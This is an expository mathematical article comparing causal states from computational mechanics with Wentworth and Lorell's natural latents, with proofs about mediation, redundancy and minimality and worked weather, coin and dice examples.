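# How causal states differ from natural latents: mediation with and without redundancy

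## Processes, summaries and the information measures used to compare them

Causal states and natural latents both summarize a large collection of uncertain quantities in a smaller variable that accounts for how those quantities depend on one another. Causal states belong to computational mechanics, a branch of the physics of complex systems that studies how much of a process's past is relevant to its future. Natural latents belong to a more recent mathematical theory of translation, which concerns when two observers who model the same world in different terms can be sure that a concept in one model has a counterpart in the other.

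A weather record shows how the two ideas can differ. *What is computational mechanics?*, an introductory article, gives the example of sensors that log air pressure and humidity at one spot. Forecasting the next readings doesn't require the whole log. A sudden fall in pressure usually means that a storm is coming and humidity will rise, and most of the older detail makes no difference. A single week of the log from last spring doesn't show whether pressure has just dropped, but it does show roughly how high the station is, because pressure averages about 1,013 hectopascals at sea level and about 900 at 1,000 metres. Any other week would show the same altitude. The forecaster needs to know both the recent drop and the altitude, but only the altitude can be read from every part of the record.

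So the information a forecaster must remember about a long series may differ from the information that any part of the series would reveal. A causal state contains all the information the forecaster must remember and no more. A natural latent is a summary that can be worked out from each part alone and that explains all the dependence between the parts.

### Information measures

The numerical examples use a simpler log, in which the station marks each day as wet or dry. In the long run half the days are wet, and each day has the same weather as the day before with probability 0.9.

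A random variable is a quantity that takes each of its possible values with some probability. For example, Tuesday's weather is wet with probability 1/2 and dry with probability 1/2.

The entropy of a random variable X measures how uncertain its value is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Tuesday's weather has an entropy of 1 bit. At a desert station where nine days in ten are dry, the entropy of a day's weather is only 0.47 bits, since the guess "dry" is usually right. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, cite Claude Shannon's interpretation of entropy as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine the value over repeated trials, with the questions chosen as well as possible. They suggest the term "effective variability" for readers who distrust a word as subjective as "uncertainty".

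Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known: H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Someone who knows Monday's weather is still 0.47 bits uncertain about Tuesday's. When H(X|Y) = 0, X is a function of Y. Much of the comparison between causal states and natural latents depends on which conditional entropies are zero.

Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). For Monday's and Tuesday's weather, it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. It is symmetric, so learning either day's weather reduces uncertainty about the other's by 0.53 bits. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two variables are independent.

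Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Monday's and Wednesday's weather share 0.32 bits of mutual information, but they share none given Tuesday's, because the chance of rain on Wednesday depends on Monday's weather only through Tuesday's. This property is called mediation, and Tuesday's weather is a mediator between the other two days. Conditioning can also create dependence. Two fair coin flips are independent, but once we know whether they match, each determines the other, so their mutual information rises from 0 to 1 bit.

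### Processes, pasts and futures

A process is a sequence of random variables, one for each moment. For convenience, we let the sequence …, X₋₁, X₀, X₁, X₂, … run without end in both directions. A process is stationary if the probability of any block of readings is the same wherever the block begins. In the wet/dry log, two wet days in a row have probability 0.45, whether they fall this week or three years from now. A log with a rainy season is not stationary, because a wet pair is more likely in some months than in others. Strict alternation (wet, dry, wet, dry) is stationary provided a fair coin decides which comes first.

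A cut at the present divides a process into two variables, the past (everything up to and including today's reading) and the future (everything after it). Each usually has infinite entropy, as an endless run of coin tosses does, but their mutual information, called the excess entropy E, can still be finite. It is 0 for coin tosses. For the wet/dry log it is 0.53 bits, the same as for two neighbouring days, because once today's weather is known, earlier days add no information about the future. Shalizi and Crutchfield list several other names for E, including "predictive information" and "stored information", and warn that the second is misleading because E is only a lower bound on the information that a process stores about its history.

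A forecaster rarely wants to keep the whole past and so needs a summary that loses nothing useful. R. A. Fisher asked that a statistic, which is any function of the data, should summarise "the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample" (quoted in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*). A statistic that does so is called sufficient. For example, ten tosses of a coin with an unknown bias can fall in 1,024 ways, but the number of heads, which has only 11 possible values, is sufficient for estimating the bias.

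A sufficient statistic can still hold useless detail. For ten coin tosses, the total number of heads is sufficient and has 11 possible values. The number of heads in the first five tosses, paired with the number in the last five, is also sufficient but has 36 possible values. *Algorithmic Statistics* gives a similar example for a normal distribution, where the sample mean is sufficient, and so is the pair of means for the odd-numbered and even-numbered samples. The minimal sufficient statistic leaves out the useless detail and can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. The total number of heads can be computed from the pair of counts, but the pair can't be computed from the total.

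For forecasting, the data are the past, and the thing to estimate is the future. Shalizi's notes *Prediction Processes* (2016) therefore call a summary of the past predictively sufficient when

I(summary; future) = I(past; future)

No summary of the past can carry more information about the future than the full past does, because processing data never increases mutual information. In the wet/dry log, today's weather alone carries the full 0.53 bits. Shalizi also explains why sufficiency matters, citing a theorem of David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick that the best forecasting strategy needs only a sufficient statistic, however errors are penalized.

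Some useful variables, such as the hidden state in a hidden Markov model, are not summaries of the readings. The hidden state changes from step to step with probabilities that depend only on its current value, and it determines the probability of each reading. Suppose the state is either "front approaching" or "settled", equally often in the long run, and the barometer falls on 80% of days in the first state and 20% in the second. After a single falling reading, the chance that a front is approaching is 80%. If the state can switch either way from one day to the next, no number of readings brings that chance to exactly 100%. A forecaster who sees only the readings therefore has to work with a probability for each state. This can take more memory than the number of hidden states suggests. *What is computational mechanics?* works through a generator with two hidden states whose best forecaster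 must distinguish three situations.

The hidden state is an example of a latent, which is any variable Λ defined jointly with the observed variables, whether or not it can be computed from them. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023) defines a latent by the probabilities of its values given the observed data. The bias of a die is a latent in this sense, and its distribution becomes narrower as the rolls accumulate. Causal states are always functions of the past, whereas natural latents need not be functions of the observed data. This difference matters later, when each is compared with its alternatives.

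A process is mixing if stretches of it become independent as the gap between them grows. We can measure the dependence that remains by mutual information, as Shalizi's survey *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* does for different parts of a series. The wet/dry log is mixing. Two days a month apart share about a millionth of a bit, and whole stretches on either side of a month-long gap share no more than that, since only the last day before the gap and the first day after it matter.

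A non-ergodic process enters one of several behaviours at the start and stays in it for ever. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) studies such mixtures and builds its two-component case from a mixture distribution (p, 1 − p), which gives the probabilities of the two components. Suppose a coin toss places the station either at a site where each day has a 90% chance of being wet or at one where each day has a 90% chance of being dry, and that the days are otherwise independent. Any two days then share 0.32 bits of information, whether they are adjacent or a thousand years apart. Any hundred days of the record identify the site with almost no chance of error. The weather station's altitude was a variable of this kind.

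A process can be ergodic without being mixing. Strict alternation with a random start is ergodic because it has only one long-run behaviour. It is not mixing, because one reading determines every other reading, however distant.

### Where the two notions come from

Causal states grew out of the physics of chaos. *Between order and chaos* (Crutchfield, 2011) describes how the discovery of deterministic chaos undid the older picture of a predictable nature, while many processes that look random turned out to follow simple rules. Physicists with a long series of measurements therefore wanted a way to find the hidden order in it without guessing its form in advance. In 1989, James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed grouping together all the pasts that lead to the same forecast and treating each group as a state of the system. Ten years later, Shalizi and Crutchfield published full proofs that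 these states are the simplest that predict as well as possible, and the first proof that they are unique.

Shalizi counts at least six independent inventions of the construction, in fields from the philosophy of science to machine learning. The oldest he knows of is the "statistical relevance basis" that the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed for explanations in the 1960s, and the most mathematically complete is the probabilist Frank Knight's work of 1975. Peter Grassberger disputes Crutchfield and Young's priority, citing a 1986 paper.

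The word "causal" is a historical accident. Shalizi, a former student of Crutchfield's, remarks that physicists use it much more casually than statisticians do. Causal states group naturally occurring histories by what tends to follow them. This grouping alone does not determine what would happen if someone intervened in the process.

Natural latents started from a problem in the philosophy of language and science. W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can agree on every testable prediction and still have entirely different internal structures. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two idealised observers, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to everything they can both observe but explain the observations with different latents. They ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. Alice and Bob can represent pairs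 such as people from different cultures, people and AI systems, or an old scientific theory and its successor. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Alice treats a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, and Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. The die's bias is Alice's candidate for a concept that must also exist somewhere in Bob's model. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) names this translation argument among the earliest motives for this line of work.

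Causal states and natural latents have very different origins, but their central properties sound almost identical. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the past and the future are independent given the causal state, and *The Past and the Future in the Present* (2010) describes the state as shielding one from the other. Wentworth and Lorell require that the parts of a system be independent given the latent. Both pairs of authors also call their variable minimal.

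Two examples in *Natural Latents: The Concepts* could also pass for descriptions of a causal state. In one, the average energy of an isolated gas is a natural latent between the gas's condition at one time and its condition much later, because it is all and only the earlier information that still matters. In the other, someone with limited memory watches one picture being drawn, has to predict a second, and keeps only the lines that the two will share.

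In the wet/dry log, today's weather is all that a forecaster needs from the past, and given today's weather, the past and the future are independent. But someone who sees only the weather from tomorrow onwards is still 0.47 bits uncertain about today's weather. Today's weather is therefore not a natural latent, because a natural latent must be recoverable from the past alone and from the future alone.

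Three questions remain. For which processes is the causal state also a natural latent? Both variables are minimal, but compared with which other variables? If every optimal forecaster of a process must arrive at its causal states, must those forecasters also share the concepts that natural latents are meant to capture?

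## Causal states and what makes them minimal

Two very different pasts can lead to the same forecast. In the wet/dry log, suppose one station has had a fortnight of rain and another has had a fortnight of drought that ended with rain today. Both have a 90% chance of rain tomorrow, and any longer sequence of wet and dry days also has the same probability at both stations, so telling the two pasts apart doesn't improve the forecast.

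Two pasts u and v are equivalent, which we write u ~ v, when

P(future | past = u) = P(future | past = v)

for stretches of the future of every length. Every past is equivalent to itself. If u ~ v then v ~ u, and if u ~ v and v ~ w then u ~ w. The relation therefore divides the pasts into classes that don't overlap. Each class is a causal state, and the map ε sends each past to its class. The random variable S = ε(past) is the causal state that the process is in now. The wet/dry log has two causal states: one contains all the pasts that end in a wet day, and the other contains all the pasts that end in a dry day.

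Two pasts can give the same forecast for the next symbol and still belong to different causal states. Consider a process that repeats 1, 1, 0 forever from a random starting point. The next symbol is certain to be 1 whether the past ends in 0 or in 0, 1. But the next two symbols are 1, 1 in the first case and 1, 0 in the second, so the two pasts belong to different causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield suggest picturing a series of ever finer groupings, where the first sorts pasts by their forecast for the next symbol, the second by their forecast for the next two, and so on. The causal states are the limit of this series.

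Independent coin tosses have one causal state, because past tosses don't change the odds. The repeating pattern 1, 1, 0 has three, one for each position in the cycle. A process can also have infinitely many causal states even when its generator has only two hidden states. In the barometer example, if the hidden state usually persists from one day to the next, different records of readings lead to infinitely many different probabilities that a front is approaching. Each probability gives a different forecast, so each corresponds to a different causal state.

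### Why past and future are independent given the causal state

The causal state S is by construction a function of the past, so H(S|past) = 0, although a finite stretch of the past may leave S uncertain. Proving mediation takes three steps.

1. The forecast given a causal state is the average of the forecasts given each past in that class. These forecasts are all the same, so averaging them changes nothing: P(future | S = ε(u)) = P(future | past = u).
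2. Someone who knows the past already knows S, so learning S as well doesn't change the forecast: P(future | past, S) = P(future | past).
3. Together these give P(future | past, S) = P(future | S). Once S is known, the rest of the past is irrelevant to the future, and I(past; future | S) = 0.

The causal state is therefore a mediator between past and future. The whole past is also a mediator, and it too is a function of the past. The causal state differs from larger mediating summaries only in retaining less information, and it takes a further argument to show that no smaller summary would also mediate.

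### Sufficiency, minimality and uniqueness

Shalizi and Crutchfield compare S with every other way of sorting pasts into classes. Any function of the past defines such a sorting, which puts two pasts in the same class whenever the function has the same value for both. They call the collection of all these sortings, or summaries, "Occam's pool", and they look for the summary that takes the least memory without losing any accuracy. Let R be any summary in the pool.

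Their first result is that S predicts as well as the whole past, and that no R predicts better. For every length L,

H(next L symbols | R) ≥ H(next L symbols | S) = H(next L symbols | past)

The inequality holds because processing the past never adds information about the future. The equality follows from step 1. Using finite stretches avoids the infinite entropy of an endless future.

R is a prescient state if it predicts as well as S at every length L. The second result, the refinement lemma, is that every class of a prescient R lies inside a single causal state. Suppose instead that one class of R contained pasts from two causal states. The forecast from that class would be a mixture of two different distributions, and a mixture like this has greater entropy than the average of its components. In the wet/dry log, a class made up equally of wet-ending and dry-ending pasts gives even odds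 for tomorrow, or 1 bit of uncertainty, while keeping the two kinds of past apart leaves 0.47 bits. The mixed class would make R a worse predictor than S, so R would not be prescient.

Each class of a prescient R thus belongs to one causal state, and anyone who knows R can work out S. In symbols, S = g(R) for some function g. Minimality follows at once, since a function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable:

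H(S) = H(g(R)) ≤ H(R)

The third result is uniqueness. Suppose that a prescient R needs no more memory than S, so that H(R) = H(S), and that this entropy is finite. The mutual information between R and S can be written in two ways:

H(S) − H(S|R) = H(R) − H(R|S)

Since S is a function of R, H(S|R) = 0. H(S) and H(R) are equal, so H(R|S) = 0 as well. R is therefore also a function of S, and the two variables differ only in the names of their values.

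All of this holds only up to pasts of probability zero. In the wet/dry log, for example, a run of wet days stretching back forever has probability zero, so a forecaster could group it with the pasts that end in a dry day and never make a worse forecast.

The proofs assume a stationary process with discrete time, discrete symbols and exactly known probabilities. *Prediction Processes* notes that Knight's 1975 version also covers continuous time and non-stationary processes.

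Minimality also depends on the forecasting task. Someone who wants to predict only the next symbol of the repeating pattern 1, 1, 0 can merge the two causal states in which that symbol is 1. This reduces the memory from log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits to 0.92 bits. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) calls the best summaries for forecasting a fixed number of steps "truncated causal states". The full causal states are minimal for forecasting futures of every length.

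### The restriction on rivals

These theorems compare causal states only with other summaries of the past, which excludes many variables that could reasonably count as the state of a system. *Occam's Quantum Razor* (Gu, Wiesner and colleagues, 2011) describes a box with two switches. At each step the box outputs 0 or 1 according to whether the switches match, and then one of them, chosen at random, flips. The output therefore alternates between 0 and 1. Recording the switch positions takes 2 bits, while a forecaster needs only the last output, which is 1 bit. The switch positions are a latent, but the theorems don't compare causal states with them because past outputs show only whether the switches match, not how each one is set.

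In this example the excluded variable is larger than the causal state, so leaving it out doesn't affect the claim that the causal state is the smallest. In other cases the excluded variable can be smaller. In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) construct hidden-state models that generate certain processes with less entropy than their causal states have. Gu and colleagues' description of the causal-state model as the "provably optimal" classical one is therefore correct for models whose state is a function of the past, but not for all classical models that generate the process.

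Shalizi and Crutchfield list the restriction among the limitations of their results but also defend it. A reader with two copies of a document can predict one almost perfectly from the other. This shows that the copies share a structure without revealing what it is, and it works equally well for a careful argument and for gibberish. For them, a pattern should be something inside the process. That is a good reason to exclude outside information when describing how a process depends on its own history, but a weaker one when comparing all the latents that different observers, such as Alice and Bob, might use.

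### From one causal state to the next

A forecaster who keeps only the causal state throws away most of the past. *Prediction Processes* raises a natural worry: tomorrow's observation might make some discarded detail relevant again. The causal states have a property called unifilarity that rules this out. The current state and the next symbol together determine the next state:

H(S_next | S, next symbol) = 0

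To see why, take two equivalent pasts u and v, a symbol a, and any later event F. The pasts give the same probability to every future, including the one in which a comes next and F follows:

P(a, then F | u) = P(a, then F | v)

They also give the same probability to a alone. If that probability isn't zero, we can divide both sides by it:

P(F | u followed by a) = P(F | v followed by a)

This holds for any F, so the two extended pasts are also equivalent. If two pasts share a causal state, adding the same possible symbol to both gives two pasts that also share a causal state, so the forecaster never needs the details that the state discards.

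The merged classes for the pattern 1, 1, 0 don't have this property. They take less memory and are enough to predict the next symbol. But someone who knows only that the next symbol is 1 can't tell, after seeing it, whether another 1 or a 0 comes next.

Even a prescient rival can fail to be unifilar. Suppose a forecaster using the wet/dry log records only today's weather and the weather two days ago. This summary is prescient because it includes today's weather. But tomorrow's summary must include yesterday's weather, which the forecaster didn't keep. Given the present summary, the next one therefore has 0.73 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.47 bits for the causal state. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no prescient rival can have less of this uncertainty than the causal state.

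The ε-machine consists of the causal states, together with the probability of emitting each symbol and moving to each next state. The sequence of states is a Markov chain, meaning that the next state depends on earlier states only through the present one, even when the observed symbols don't form such a chain. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the ε-machine "deterministic", a term from automata theory that can mislead because the symbols are usually random. Later authors prefer "unifilar". Some of them define the ε-machine without mentioning pasts, as the minimal unifilar model that generates the process. Travers and Crutchfield (2011) relate this definition to the original one in *Equivalence of History and Generator ϵ-Machines*.

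### Statistical complexity and excess entropy

The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of its causal state, C_μ = H(S). By the minimality theorem, it is the least memory, in bits, that any summary of the past needs to predict optimally. Without that theorem, we could learn little about the process from C_μ, because adding useless detail to the states could increase it.

The excess entropy E can't exceed C_μ, and the proof has two parts. Since S is a function of the past, adding S to the past changes nothing, and the chain rule for mutual information gives

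E = I(past; future) = I(S; future) + I(past; future | S)

The last term is zero by mediation, so E = I(S; future). By the definition of mutual information,

E = H(S) − H(S | future) = C_μ − H(S | future) ≤ C_μ

because a conditional entropy is never negative. The two quantities are equal exactly when the future determines the causal state. The gap between them is the crypticity, the part of the causal state that the future never reveals.

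For the repeating pattern 1, 1, 0, E and C_μ are both 1.58 bits, because anyone who sees the future can tell which position the cycle was in. For other processes, E can be finite while C_μ is infinite, which *Taxonomy of Prediction* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2025) describes as typical of processes generated by hidden Markov models. E is the same whether we read a record forwards or backwards, but C_μ can differ, because predicting the future can take a different amount of memory from reconstructing the past.

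### The perturbed coin

The perturbed coin is a standard example in which all these quantities are easy to calculate. At each step, a jolt turns over a coin in a box with probability r, where r is strictly between 0 and 1, and an observer then records which side is up. The wet/dry log is the same process with r = 0.1 and different names for the symbols.

The next symbol is heads with probability 1 − r if the last was heads, and with probability r if the last was tails. Earlier symbols make no difference once the last one is known. When r isn't 1/2, the two forecasts differ, so the process has two causal states, the pasts ending in heads and the pasts ending in tails.

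In the long run the coin must turn from heads to tails as often as from tails to heads. If h is the probability of heads, this means hr = (1 − h)r, so h = 1/2. The two causal states are equally likely, so C_μ = 1 bit.

To find E, let X₀ be the last symbol in the past, which is also the causal state, and let X₁, X₂, … be the future. The chain rule gives

E = I(X₀; X₁) + I(X₀; X₂, X₃, … | X₁)

The second term is zero, because the coin's later history depends on X₀ only through X₁. That leaves

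E = H(X₁) − H(X₁|X₀) = 1 − H(r)

where H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r) is the entropy of a single event with probability r.

| Probability of turning over, r | C_μ (bits) | E (bits) | Best chance of guessing the next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.92 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.53 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.12 | 70% |
| 0.49 | 1 | 0.0003 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Values of r above 1/2 mirror those below it. At r = 0.99 the coin almost always alternates, and E is again 0.92 bits.

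*Thermodynamics of complexity and pattern manipulation* (2015) considers a larger prescient rival for the same process, a machine that stores the last two symbols. Its memory has an entropy of 1 + H(r), or 1.47 bits at r = 0.1, but it forecasts no better than a machine that stores one symbol. Its four classes split each of the two causal states into two, and the function g from the refinement lemma recovers the causal state by dropping the older symbol.

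C_μ is exactly 1 bit only because the coin is symmetric. Suppose that at the desert station, where nine days in ten are dry, a wet day follows a dry one with probability 0.05, and a dry day follows a wet one with probability 0.45. There are still two causal states, but they are no longer equally likely. The formulas that Ruebeck and colleagues give for all two-symbol chains of this kind yield a C_μ of 0.47 bits and an E of 0.11 bits.

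For the perturbed coin at r = 0.49, the forecaster must keep a full bit of memory to raise the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 51%. At r = 1/2, every past gives the same forecast, so the two causal states merge and C_μ jumps from 1 to 0. E, by contrast, shrinks smoothly to zero as r approaches 1/2. Tan, Terno and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Quantifying Complexity with Quantum Mechanics*, find the jump surprising in a measure of structure. They also note that C_μ can rise steadily as a system approaches complete randomness, even though it is zero for a completely random system.

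The jump follows from the definition of equivalence. Two pasts belong to different causal states if their forecasts differ at all, and C_μ depends on how often each state occurs, not on how much the forecasts differ. An observer would need about 10,000 tosses before r = 0.49 stood two standard deviations away from r = 1/2. The thesis *Modelle stochastischer Prozesse in diskreter Zeit und zugehörige Komplexitätsmaße* (2010) proves that statistical complexity is lower semi-continuous, so C_μ can jump only downwards at a limit. The limit of a sequence of processes may be simpler than all of them, as the fair coin is, but its complexity can't exceed a bound that holds for every process in the sequence.

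## Natural latents and what redundancy adds

Given the causal state, the past and future are independent, but someone who sees only the future may be unable to work out which causal state the process was in. Natural latents must also satisfy a redundancy condition, which rules this out.

When a sealed container of gas has settled to an even temperature, each small region holds enough molecules to determine that temperature very precisely. Someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the molecules in one region by examining another some distance away, because chaotic motion has destroyed any finer connection between them. Temperature therefore accounts for what the two regions have in common. Wentworth and Lorell use it as a standard example of a natural latent.

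### The two conditions

Divide the observed variables into parts X₁, …, X_n, which might be regions of a gas, days in a log or batches of die rolls. A latent Λ satisfies mediation exactly when, for each of its values λ,

P(x₁, …, x_n | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) × … × P(x_n | λ)

In practice some dependence usually remains. Λ satisfies mediation to within ε_med when

H(X₁|Λ) + … + H(X_n|Λ) − H(X₁, …, X_n|Λ) ≤ ε_med

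The left side is the conditional total correlation, which *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* equates with Wentworth and Lorell's measure of mediation error. For two parts, it is I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

Redundancy requires that each part determine the latent:

H(Λ|X_i) = 0 for every i, or at most ε_red in the approximate case

If H(Λ|X_i) is at most ε bits, the best guess of Λ from X_i is wrong with probability at most ε/2.

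A latent that satisfies mediation is a mediator, one that satisfies redundancy is a redund, and a natural latent is both. Either condition is easy to meet alone. The complete set of observations is always a mediator because it leaves nothing uncertain, and a constant is always a redund because it can be known without any data. Wentworth and Lorell explain in their first account of the mathematics that mediation sets a lower limit on how much information a latent can have, while redundancy sets an upper limit.

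An approximate natural latent is informative only if its errors are small compared with the dependence it is supposed to explain. A constant, for example, has zero redundancy error, and with two parts its mediation error is all of I(X₁;X₂). If the two parts share only 0.01 bits of information, the constant is a natural latent to within 0.01 bits, even though it explains none of their dependence.

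A mediator need not be a redund. Suppose a die is equally likely to be fair or loaded, and that the loaded die shows six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time. Given the kind of die, the rolls are independent, so the kind of die is a mediator. But it is not a redund, because one roll is only weak evidence of which kind it is. A six raises the chance that the die is loaded from 50% to 75%, and any other face lowers it to 37.5%. After one roll, an average of 0.91 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains.

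If the parts are two single rolls, the kind of die is a mediator but far from a redund. If the parts are two batches of 100 rolls, either batch leaves at most about a thousandth of a bit of uncertainty about the kind of die, so the kind of die is very nearly a natural latent. The die and the latent are the same in both cases, so whether a latent is natural depends on how we divide the observations into parts.

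### Weaker forms of redundancy

The literature uses four versions of redundancy. They differ in how many parts of the data an observer may consult and in whether those parts must determine the latent or only carry as much information about it as the full data do.

| | One part is enough (strong) | All parts but one are enough (weak) |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | X_i leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ | The parts other than X_i leave at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ |
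| Stochastic | Given X_i, the other parts add at most ε bits about Λ | Given the other parts, X_i adds at most ε bits about Λ |

With two parts, strong and weak redundancy are the same, because leaving out one part leaves a single part. With three, they can differ. Let A, B and C be independent fair coin flips, and let X₁ = (A, B), X₂ = (B, C) and X₃ = (C, A). Any two parts reveal all three flips, so the triple (A, B, C) satisfies weak redundancy exactly. It is also a mediator. But each part alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the triple, so the triple does not satisfy strong redundancy. No flip appears in all three parts, so the only exact strong redund is a constant.

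Weak redundancy suits cases where each part is small. The bias of a die is hard to estimate from one roll, but 999 rolls out of 1,000 give nearly the same estimate as the full set. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the exact frequencies in the 1,000 rolls are a poor substitute for the bias. Anyone who knows those frequencies and 999 of the rolls can deduce the missing roll, so the rolls are dependent given the frequencies. The bias avoids this problem because it remains somewhat uncertain even when all the rolls are known.

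Stochastic redundancy allows a latent to contain noise that even all the data would not resolve. A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a bathroom mirror that may fog up and a person who may get goose pimples, depending on the temperature. If both happen on exactly the days when the temperature is below a certain threshold, looking at the mirror tells you as much about the temperature as looking at both, though the exact temperature remains uncertain. Temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic natural latent is whether the temperature is below the threshold.

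In the exact case, whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too. The approximate case is much harder. The proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, from August 2025, contained an invalid step that nobody could repair. A new, computer-checked proof followed in August 2026 for the case of two parts. It shows that some deterministic latent has a total error at most a fixed multiple of the total error of any stochastic one. Later work reduced this multiple from 1,771 to 96, and numerical experiments suggest that the smallest valid multiple is near 2. With a multiple of 96, the guarantee is useful only when the stochastic error is very small.

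"Redundancy" on its own means the strong deterministic form, H(Λ|X_i) ≤ ε_red for every i. Wentworth and Lorell adopted this form in September 2025, and it leads to much simpler theorems.

### A mediator determines every redund

Let M be any mediator and Λ any redund over the same parts. The central theorem of natural latents bounds how uncertain Λ can be to someone who knows M:

H(Λ|M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

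In the exact case, both errors are zero and Λ is a function of M. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains this intuitively by comparing M to a pipe between X₁ and X₂, which information must pass through to be present at both ends. The information in Λ is present at both ends, so it must also be in M.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams. It also follows from standard inequalities in three steps.

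1. Split the uncertainty about Λ into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that it would leave:
H(Λ|M) = I(Λ;X₁|M) + H(Λ|M,X₁)
The last term is at most ε_red, because X₁ alone leaves no more than that and knowing M as well can't increase uncertainty.

2. Adding X₂ to Λ can only increase the information about X₁, so
I(Λ;X₁|M) ≤ I(Λ,X₂;X₁|M) = I(X₂;X₁|M) + I(Λ;X₁|M,X₂)

3. The term I(X₂;X₁|M) is at most ε_med by mediation. The term I(Λ;X₁|M,X₂) is at most H(Λ|M,X₂), which is at most ε_red because X₂ nearly determines Λ.

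The bound is the sum of the three errors. The argument uses only two parts, so with strong redundancy the bound doesn't get worse as the number of parts grows. With weak redundancy, no single part nearly determines Λ, so a similar argument has to include the parts one at a time, and each adds an error. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating 1,000 die rolls as two parts, the first 500 and the last 500.

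Three corollaries follow when Λ is a natural latent.

Λ is the smallest mediator. It is a redund, so every mediator M determines it. In the exact case, Λ = g(M) for some function g, so H(Λ) ≤ H(M). In the gas, the full history of all the molecules between the two regions is also a mediator, and it determines the temperature.

Λ is the largest redund. As a mediator, it determines every other redund. For example, either region is enough to tell whether the gas is hotter than 50 °C, and that fact is a function of the temperature.

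**Uniqueness.** If Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents over the same parts, each determines the other, so they differ only in the names of their values. In the approximate case, each leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the other.

The refinement lemma for causal states has the same form, because its smallest variable is also a function of each of its rivals. But the rivals in that lemma are summaries of the past, whereas M can be any latent, including one that can't be calculated from the observations.

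Stochastic redundancy gives a weaker theorem and needs an extra assumption. Let X₁, X₂ and M be three independent coin flips, and let Λ record whether X₁ and M match. M is a mediator because X₁ and X₂ are independent with or without it. Λ passes the stochastic test because X₁ and X₂, even together, carry no information about it. Yet M and Λ together determine X₁, so Λ adds a bit of information about the observations that M lacks. To exclude such cases, a March 2025 version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper requires the two latents to be independent given the observations. Deterministic redundancy excludes this example without that assumption, since X₁ leaves a full bit of uncertainty about Λ.

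### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The median is the side that came up more often, with a tie counted as heads. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips.

The two batches are the parts X₁ and X₂. The bias is an exact mediator, so ε_med = 0. Let Λ be the median of the first batch. The first batch determines it completely, but the second batch determines it only approximately, because a nearly fair coin may favour heads in one batch and tails in the other. Adding up all 1,001² combinations of head counts gives

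H(Λ|X₂) = 0.058 bits

A rough estimate confirms the figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the first batch's median is still seriously uncertain given the second batch only when the bias is within 0.03 of 1/2. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then on the order of 1 bit.

With ε_red = 0.058, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. One of the two redundancy errors is zero, so keeping them separate halves this bound. If we approximate the head counts by normal distributions, the true value of H(Λ|bias) is about 0.04 bits, and the medians of the two batches disagree about 1.8% of the time.

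The median is a good redund but not a natural latent. It contains at most 1 bit, while the two batches share about 3.9 bits of mutual information. Given the median, the batches still share about 2.9 bits. For example, a first batch with 600 heads has the same median as one with 900, but the two lead to very different expectations about the second batch.

The bias would be a better candidate, but no batch determines it exactly. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* therefore describes the bias of a die as natural only "to reasonable precision". Rounding the bias more coarsely makes it easier to recover from each batch but leaves more of the dependence between batches unexplained.

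### What Alice can guarantee about Bob's concepts

In the translation problem, Alice has a latent Λ_A and Bob has a latent Λ_B. Both are mediators, because each observer wants to account for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. By the translation theorem, Alice can be sure that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whichever mediator Bob uses, if and only if Λ_A is a natural latent.

The "if" half is the first corollary. If Λ_A is a natural latent, then every mediator determines it, including Λ_B.

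The "only if" half depends on how much freedom Bob has.

1. Bob may use any mediator, and X₁ itself is one. Given X₁, there is nothing left to learn about X₁, so I(X₁;X₂|X₁) = 0.
2. If Bob does use X₁ as his latent, Alice's guarantee requires that X₁ determine her latent: H(Λ_A|X₁) = 0.
3. Bob may equally well use X₂, so the guarantee also requires H(Λ_A|X₂) = 0.

Alice doesn't know which choice Bob has made, so her latent must satisfy both requirements, which together are exactly the redundancy condition. We also assumed that her latent is a mediator, so it is a natural latent.

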